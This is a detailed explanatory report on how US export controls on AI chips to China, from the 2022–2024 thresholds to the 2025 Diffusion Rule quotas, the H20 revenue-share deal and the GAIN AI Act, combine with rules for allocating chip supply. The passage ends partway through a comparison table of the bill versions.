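# How US rules on allocating AI chips combine with export controls on China

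## US export controls on AI chips up to the end of 2024

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before sending certain high-performance processors to certain countries or buyers. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022, mainly to keep China from using American hardware to modernize its armed forces and surveillance. It widened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the Californian company Nvidia. Data centers link thousands of them to train and run AI models.

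Since 2025, the US government has added, or tried to add, rules that divide a limited supply of chips among buyers. These rules and the older export controls can now apply to the same order. How they combine depends on the details of the export controls, including the calculation that determines whether a chip needs a license.

### How licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which made it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security.

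Most US exports do not need a license. An exporter needs one only when the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require it for the item, destination, recipient or use. The EAR sort sensitive items into numbered classifications, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. This report uses "covered chips" for items in these and a few related classifications. License requirements also apply after the goods leave the United States. If a company in Dubai resells a covered chip to a buyer in China, the sale is a reexport and can require a license just as the original shipment did. A transfer between two firms inside China can also require one.

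How close a license requirement comes to a ban depends largely on the review policy that BIS publishes with it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts and can approve it with conditions. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless there is a strong reason to refuse it.

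Under the first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applications to send covered chips to China faced a presumption of denial. For chipmaking equipment going to a factory in China, officials reviewed applications case by case if the factory's owner was headquartered in the United States or a partner country. They considered the level of the technology and the factory's customers and compliance plans. BIS expected the new chip requirements to add 1,600 applications a year.

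The choice of licensing policy matters for the later allocation rules because officials can attach a condition about American supply only to a license they are willing to grant. While Chinese orders for covered chips faced a presumption of denial, officials had almost no licenses to which they could add such a condition.

### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, and a finished chip can travel from there to Shenzhen without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to some foreign-made goods because they were produced using American technology.

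The foreign direct product rule for AI chips applies only if a chip meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential machinery is itself the product of such technology. Second, under the 2022 rule, the seller had to know that the chip was headed for China or for a computer headed there. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking where the chip is going.

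The production test excludes very little because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a later rule aimed at chipmaking equipment, presumes that any integrated circuit was made with at least one American tool. In practice, whether the controls cover a chip depends on its destination.

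A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore gave manufacturers a rule of thumb. If a customer headquartered in China orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the manufacturer should assume that it needs a license until it can establish otherwise.

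BIS applies stricter controls to organizations on its Entity List, which names companies and institutes it regards as security risks. In 2022 it extended the reach of the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese entries on the list, including the national supercomputing centers and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

### October 2022: computing power and connection speed

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power. That score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

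Bit length is the number of binary digits that hold each number in a calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would overstate the performance of a chip whose maker rated it at low precision. Multiplying the count by the bit length removes most of that effect. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

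In 2023 BIS gave the measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI computation consists largely of these steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the data sheet figure can usually be used as 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

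Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits for its H100, the chip that most large AI developers wanted in 2023, but the chip reaches that speed only when it can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion, so the H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The later H200 has the same TPP because it has more and faster memory but the same arithmetic units. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs about 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 296 × 8, or 2,368, which is 15 percent of the H100's.

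The 2022 thresholds almost exactly matched the specifications of Nvidia's previous leading chip, the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin. But a chip needed a license only if it met both, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing either the computing power or the transfer rate. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same AI computing power but a transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 needed no license under 3A090, even though its computing power was more than three times the threshold.

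The rule tested connection speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Those chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave them idle. The cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second slowed this exchange, but engineers can arrange the work so that less data has to move. A year later BIS wrote that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it.

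The 2022 rule also included controls based on a chip's use rather than its score. A seller needed a license for a wider range of chips if it knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations a second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 6,400 square feet of floor with racks six and a half feet high). A few thousand chips that each score well below the 4,800 threshold can reach that performance. These controls received less attention than the thresholds at the time, but the government relied on them in the 2025 dispute over the H20.

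### October 2023: density and headquarters

A year later, BIS rewrote the chip thresholds to stop sales of products engineered to fall just below the earlier limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The central change, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, was that BIS replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of its connection speed, so the rules covered both the A800 and the H800.

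Performance density is the computing power packed into each unit of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only area made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap silicon made with older technology. BIS added the measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are equally powerful when combined.

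The H100, for example, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same performance density, because TPP and area would shrink in proportion. To cover such chips, the 2023 rule set up two tiers.

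The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The quarter-size H100 falls into this tier. A chip one tenth the size of an H100 would not, because its TPP would be 1,583, but a buyer would have to connect ten of them to match one H100.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers mid-range data-center chips. These have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to China under a license exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual license, if they first notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the government raised no objection within 25 days. The exception excluded military users. A follow-up rule in 2024, announced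 in BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, clarified that computers containing these chips needed the same notification.

BIS set looser rules for gaming chips. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers fell outside 3A090 if its TPP was below 4,800. Above that threshold, exporters could use the notification procedure. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon released a slightly weaker version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP below 4,800.

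The table sets Nvidia's main data-center chips against both sets of thresholds, using the ratings that Nvidia and the trade press have published.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Meets the 2022 thresholds | Meets the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100, H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
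| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule, and the chip's specifications follow almost directly from the rule's thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. Chipmaking machines can print a single die of at most about 860 square millimeters, so the practical limit for a one-die chip was a TPP just under 2,400. At that level the density must stay below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimeters. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimeter die as in the H100 but switched off most of its computing capacity, giving the H20 a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

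This made the chip permitted for China wasteful to produce, since a full-size die yielded about a seventh of the usual computing power. But neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of fast memory that could deliver about 4 terabytes a second, and both figures were higher than the standard H100's. When a trained model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's stored values from memory than calculating with them. The H20 was therefore much better at generating text than you would expect from its TPP.

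The other part of the 2023 rule concerned buyers. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China, and responded in two ways.

A rule that took effect in November 2023 extended the license requirement for covered chips to more countries. The Export Administration Regulations sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China, and Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise concerns over national security or missile technology. The rule required a license for all three groups, except for countries that also appear on a list of close US partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for D:5 countries and Macau, which it treats alongside China, with a presumption of denial. For the remaining countries, several of them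 in the Middle East, BIS generally applied a presumption of approval. It required licenses for these countries so that officials could see shipments that might be sent on to China.

The second response was the headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The EAR apply the same test to Macau and the other D:5 countries. A data center in Malaysia owned by a Beijing-based group therefore needs a license for an H100, with a presumption of denial, although an unconnected Malaysian firm needed none in 2023. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, so that a Chinese-owned buyer could not avoid the test by having chips shipped directly from TSMC to a third country.

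The test is easier to apply than most rules about corporate control. It depends on one fact about the buyer and its ultimate parent, and does not require investigating minority shareholders or where the money comes from. This simplicity also means that a company with no Chinese parent passes even if all its customers are Chinese.

### December 2024: memory

By 2024 the thresholds covered Nvidia's best chips, but China was also designing its own AI chips, which needed imported parts. The most important of these was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. An AI processor can work only as fast as its memory supplies data. BIS observed that almost all advanced data-center chips use HBM and that Chinese ones relied on foreign supplies.

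BIS therefore created a new entry, 3A090.c, for memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Bandwidth density is the memory's data rate divided by the area it occupies. A stack that occupies 110 square millimeters exceeds this limit if it delivers more than 220 gigabytes per second, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it. BIS divided by area for the same reason as with processors. A limit on bandwidth alone would have allowed buyers to use a larger number of smaller stacks instead.

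Exports of such memory to China needed a license, and exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. BIS used the headquarters test to decide how to treat applications. It presumed approval for companies in China with no Chinese parent and denial for Chinese companies, which also needed a license outside China. A narrow license exception let American and allied suppliers send less advanced stacks, below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, directly to the plants that package them with processors. If an outside plant did the packaging, the supplier had to check that the number of stacks returned matched the number sent, and report any unexplained gap of more than 1 percent.

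The same rule extended US authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, again through new foreign direct product rules. This was meant to make it harder for Chinese factories to produce advanced processors themselves.

The new entry applied to HBM sold separately. HBM packaged with a processor whose main function is computing was still covered by the older tests, which were based only on TPP and performance density. Samsung now needed a license to sell a stack of HBM to a Chinese chip designer, while Nvidia could still sell that designer's competitors the H20, which contains several such stacks. BIS may have judged that a complete but limited chip was less worrying than a component that could go into a stronger Chinese chip. None of the three rules restricted the H20. For chips in the lower tier that would have qualified for the notification procedure, BIS added a policy of case-by-case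 review, an early exception to the presumption of denial for China.

### Barring a buyer and dividing a supply

All three rules determine whether a sale needs a license based on the chip and the buyer. None of them sets a number of chips for any country or customer, so a license requirement applies to one H100 as much as to ten thousand. If BIS refuses a sale, the rules don't specify what should happen to the chip.

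Unlike an export control, an allocation rule divides a limited supply of chips among buyers, either by quota, which fixes how many each may have, or by priority, which fixes who comes first. Such a rule makes sense only when demand exceeds supply, as it normally did in 2023 and 2024, when AI developers waited months for H100s and Nvidia decided whose orders to fill first.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter, Chinese companies want 20,000 of them, and everyone else wants 130,000. If BIS refuses the Chinese orders, the shortage falls from 50,000 chips to 30,000, and Nvidia still chooses which customers go without. The chips that China does not get may go to a startup in Texas, a cloud company in Paris or a sovereign fund in the Gulf. The export rules give none of these buyers priority, as long as each is eligible. American customers probably gain something from the ban because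 they face fewer competing bidders, but no rule reserves that gain for them.

Export controls may free up little supply for American buyers, because Chinese buyers who are barred from one chip can order a weaker one that is still allowed. Each Nvidia H20 needed a full-size TSMC die, advanced packaging and HBM stacks, all of which were scarce and also needed for the H100. An additional H20 did not always mean one fewer H100, since Nvidia could presumably use some dies for the H20 that were too flawed for the H100. But a control with a threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just below it, and those chips are made in the same factories. People who worry about what China can do with the chips may accept this because the H20 is weaker, but it leaves less supply for American companies waiting for their orders, a problem the export rules do not address.

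A strict enough export ban can also leave no sales to China for a rule giving American buyers priority to restrict. When the government relaxes the ban, chips sold to China might otherwise have gone to other buyers, so it matters in practice who comes first. Most allocation proposals since 2025 date from periods when the ban was being relaxed.

### Renting chips abroad

At the end of 2024, the controls had one large gap, which BIS had known about for more than a year. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent time on them from a cloud provider over the internet. A developer in Hangzhou could train a model on servers in Singapore, or even Virginia, without taking possession of a chip.

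The EAR cover exports, reexports and transfers of items, but when a customer uses a distant server, the chip stays in the same place and with the same owner. BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity is a service and not in itself an export of the computer. The headquarters test did not change this. It stopped a Chinese cloud company from equipping its own data center in Singapore, as BIS intended. It did not apply to a Singaporean company that bought the same chips and rented them to the same Chinese developers, because the buyer was not Chinese. As Reuters reported, companies in Singapore and some other countries could buy advanced chips for their data centers without a license.

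A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate the practice. It asked cloud companies for their views on possible measures, including a requirement to verify their customers' identities. The December 2024 rule made no change on this point, and BIS did not make Chinese users' renting of computers abroad a ground for requiring a license until November 2026.

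## January to August 2025: country quotas, their abandonment and the H20 deal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) capped the amount of AI computing power that most countries could buy from American chip companies. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US rule for allocating AI chips. It took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

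### Three groups of countries

Under the earlier controls, an H100 needed a license only if it was going to certain countries or a company with a Chinese parent. The Diffusion Rule required a license for the upper tier of covered chips worldwide, with exceptions for buyers that BIS trusted. Lower-tier chips stayed under the old rules, and the H20 remained outside both tiers. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so the EAR applied to upper-tier chips shipped from TSMC's factories to any country.

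The favored group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and France. BIS chose countries whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A company in one of these countries could buy covered chips without an individual license if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in the group. The company had to certify that it would not transfer the chips to anyone outside the group without permission.

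BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, the rest of Country Group D:5 and Macau, and for companies headquartered there but operating elsewhere.

The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, received quotas. They included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also divided the European Union, with ten members in the favored group and 17 outside it. A French company could buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it, while a Polish one had to share a national quota.

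### The quotas in numbers of H100s

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the licensed chips reached an aggregate TPP of 790 million. After that it would refuse them. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, it works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That is about half the number of H100s that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed in a single data center in Memphis in 2024. Because the cap was on total computing power, a country that bought newer chips would have reached it with fewer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed about 22,000 B200s.

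Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. BIS could double a country's cap if its government gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. Every license application needed a purchase order, which made it hard for sellers to reserve quota for deals that might never happen. The rule gave no buyer within a country priority over another, so the quota would have gone to whoever obtained licenses first.

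Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the national quota. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, unless it or its parent was in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. But BIS did not limit the number of unrelated buyers in a country. Thirty of them could have imported about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the national quota for three years.

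Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS has vetted in advance and that can receive shipments without individual licenses. The Diffusion Rule created two versions of this status for data centers.

Companies headquartered in the favored group could seek universal status, which allowed them to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while all the Malaysian buyers who depended on individual licenses had to share 49,900.

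National status was open to companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau, but each authorization covered one country and had its own limit. BIS set the limit at the cluster size it thought would be about 12 months behind the most advanced. The limit rose over time because BIS expected developers to need ever larger clusters.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
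|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Individual licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

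In return for these larger amounts, a validated company had to meet US government standards for computer security, vet its staff and report its chip inventory to BIS twice a year. It also had to avoid ties to the Chinese military and remove Chinese AI chips from its supply chain. An applicant for national status had to explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

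### What the quotas added to the controls on China

The headquarters test had left companies with no Chinese parent able to resell their chips to China or rent them to Chinese developers, and BIS wanted the quotas to close both gaps.

The worldwide license requirement was meant to let officials see where large shipments went, and the quota limited how many chips could be diverted from any one country. Even if buyers in one country diverted every chip they received under individual licenses, China would gain at most the equivalent of 49,900 H100s from them. The Diffusion Rule added a limit on quantity to controls that had been based only on the type of chip and the buyer.

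BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, but it attached conditions on renting to the chips. Buyers in the favored group had to promise not to rent companies from outside the group computing power for training the most advanced AI models. Validated end users accepted a similar condition. The ban applied only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, remained private. BIS exempted models that were no more capable than the best model whose weights anyone could download.

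A Chinese company could therefore still rent H100s in Tokyo to train a smaller model or run a finished one. The exception for small orders set no conditions on renting. BIS could accept this because 1,700 H100s are too few to train the largest models. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while a cluster of 49,900 would need about two months.

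The quotas were also intended to keep most data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS based its limits on the size of training clusters and the risk of diversion, without considering how many chips Nvidia could make or how many American customers were waiting for them. Any favored buyer, American or foreign, could have bought the chips that a capped country could not. The rule came closest to putting American needs first by requiring US companies with universal status to keep half of their computing power in the United States. This requirement restricted where those companies could put their chips but did not give American customers priority in buying them.

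### The companion rule for chip factories

Limits on finished Nvidia chips would achieve less if Chinese companies could have their own designs made at TSMC. In October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a die made by TSMC, although US controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Another company had apparently placed the order.

A day after publishing the quotas, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the 2023 rule of thumb for manufacturers with a legal presumption, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the number in the old rule, could exceed the thresholds. A customer could also order modest dies and have a packaging company combine several into a product that needed a license. The manufacturer might never find out, because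 contracts could prevent it from studying the design, and it could not always tell from a design file how fast a chip would be.

Under the new rule, a manufacturer had to assume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was in the upper tier of covered chips and needed a license. It could set the presumption aside in one of three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, whose own statements about a chip's performance the manufacturer could accept.
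- **A designer from Taiwan or a partner country.** Such a company could qualify temporarily without being on the list if it had no Chinese parent and gave the manufacturer information about itself and its orders. The manufacturer had to pass this on to BIS every quarter. From April 2026 the designer also had to apply for a place on the list.
- **A trusted count of transistors.** The manufacturer, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion.

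BIS chose these tests because a chip manufacturer always knows which process it is using, and a packaging company can count the transistors in what it assembles. Neither has to rely on an unknown customer's description of its own chip. The rule made the thresholds harder to evade, though it did not limit how many chips anyone could buy. Any quota expressed in TPP also depends on accurate performance figures. The government kept the rule when it withdrew the quotas.

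### Objections and the decision not to enforce

Nvidia criticized the Diffusion Rule on the day BIS released it. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the company called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that bureaucracy and weaker competition would squander America's technological lead. Nvidia also argued that the rule would do nothing for US security. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the rule as a way to keep the best AI technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries.

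Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, and its claim about security is hard to reconcile with reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through third countries. But Switzerland faced the same cap as countries where diversion was a much greater concern, and governments that considered themselves US allies resented it. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the May decision as a response to complaints from other countries and the technology industry.

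The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave similar reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not argue that the quotas would have failed to prevent diversion. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it.

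On the same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. One warned companies about the legal risk of using Chinese AI chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend line, and another advised them on protecting their supply chains against diversion. The third, on using American chips to train Chinese AI models, relied on what the law firm Reed Smith (2025) called catch-all controls, which require a license for otherwise unrestricted items if the seller knows of a forbidden use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. For data centers in third countries, BIS had thus replaced a numerical limit with a test of what the seller knew. A cloud company that rented chips to an ordinary Chinese software developer would usually not know of any forbidden use.

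### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the Diffusion Rule stayed in the EAR for more than a year after the announcement. During that time, its text still required a worldwide license and contained the national quotas. In February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quoted the government's official agenda, which described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. As late as August, a copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile still contained instructions for applicants on calculating TPP for countries with a quota.

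Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether BIS was allowed to suspend the rule this way. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO cannot order BIS to enforce anything, so the opinion had little immediate effect.

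The conflict between BIS's announced policy and its written rule made exporters' legal position less secure. Suppose a company had shipped 5,000 H100s to Switzerland in July 2025 without a license or validated status. The shipment would have followed the policy but broken the rule. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue the company until July 2030. The company could argue that it had relied on the press release. Pillsbury also warned of complications under a separate EAR provision that forbids dealing in illegally exported goods. That provision could affect businesses that later resold or serviced the chips.

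The unenforced text also made it unclear how far the controls on China reached. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the headquarters test for upper-tier chips out of the section that had contained it since 2023 and into the new worldwide license requirement. It left the test for lower-tier chips where it was. After May 2025, exporters therefore knew that a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia needed a license for a mid-range chip, but they could not be sure that it needed one for an H100.

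More than a year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS settled the question by stating that the test still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The policy of non-enforcement covered only chips for companies without a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS added that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide." This left the position unclear for Chinese-owned data centers abroad that may have bought H100s during the uncertainty.

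### The H20: from license requirement to revenue share

In the spring of 2025, while BIS was preparing to abandon limits on third countries, it tightened the controls on China. On April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to Chinese customers, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308 chip.

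BIS imposed the new limits by notifying the companies directly, without changing the published thresholds, which still did not account for memory. The EAR allow this when officials see an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. The stated risk was that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that BIS had controlled since 2022. The method was quick, but other companies learned of the limits mainly because Nvidia had to inform its investors.

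Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter before the requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The ban lasted about three months. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. Twenty security experts and former officials wrote to Lutnick to object, partly because the H20 is so good at running trained models. They were right about the chip's performance, but it was harder to judge whether the sales would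 make China more dependent, because Chinese companies could buy H20s and continue developing their own chips.

The license requirement remained in place, but officials were now willing to approve applications and so could ask for something in return. On August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down. At 15 percent, the government would have received $375 million from the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia had been unable to ship in the spring.

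BIS had often attached conditions to licenses, usually on who could use a product and for what. Taking a share of revenue does not reduce any military risk from a chip, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Lawyers also questioned whether the government could charge for exports, since the Constitution forbids taxes on them and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications.

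The payment also did nothing for American customers waiting for chips. In late July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC in addition to its existing stock. Making new H20s, unlike selling those in stock, would use factory capacity and memory that other products also needed. The order had an aggregate TPP of about 710 million, or 90 percent of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland over three years through individual licenses. Yet no rule limited how many H20s China could buy or required Nvidia to serve American customers first.

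In the end, the Chinese government limited the sales. On July 31, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. By late August, the US government had licensed sales to some Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under those licenses. Nvidia told investors that US officials expected at least 15 percent of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

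## August to December 2025: the GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers

After the August deal over the H20, US officials were willing to license AI chip sales to China, but no rule protected American customers who wanted the same manufacturing capacity. Members of Congress from both parties responded by proposing the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have made sellers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Unlike the country quotas of January 2025, it would not have limited the quantity of chips exported. Congress left it out of the law it passed in December.

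Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the proposal in September as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The text appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, filed a similar amendment in the House. The sponsors then introduced narrower, more detailed versions as separate bills: the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on October 31 and the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on November 6.

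### Which sales the Act covered

The Senate bill would have required sellers to get a license before sending an advanced chip to any company that was located in a "country of concern" or had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, there. The countries of concern were those in Country Group D:5, the embargoed countries in Group E, Macau and Hong Kong. The bill would have put the headquarters test into statute.

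The bill covered everything in classifications 3A090 and 4A090, along with functionally equivalent products, and repeated the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also added a test that BIS's published thresholds lacked. A chip needed a license if it met any of these limits:

- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- connection speed of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
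- a sum of the two of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second

The H20 stayed below the older thresholds, but its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bill's limit. The bill excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards.

### What the seller had to certify

Each license application had to include a certification that American customers had priority. BIS had to refuse any application without one.

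The central requirement was a right of first refusal, which lets one party buy goods before the owner sells them to someone else. The seller had to announce publicly that Americans could inquire about the chips and allow at least 15 business days for responses. It then had to give preference to any American buyer that asked for some or all of the chips and took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

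The seller also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one made with a substantially similar process, infrastructure or supply. An order counted toward the backlog only if a purchase order, contract or similar document specified its quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller had failed, or was about to fail, to deliver it within commercially standard lead times.

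Another condition was that the seller could not reasonably foresee, based on what it knew and had told investors, that the export would cause a backlog or reduce critical production capacity for American customers within 12 months. The last was that the seller did not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms than it offered Americans.

The three texts differed on several points that would have mattered to buyers and sellers.

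| | September amendment in the Senate | House bill, October 31 | Senate bill, November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
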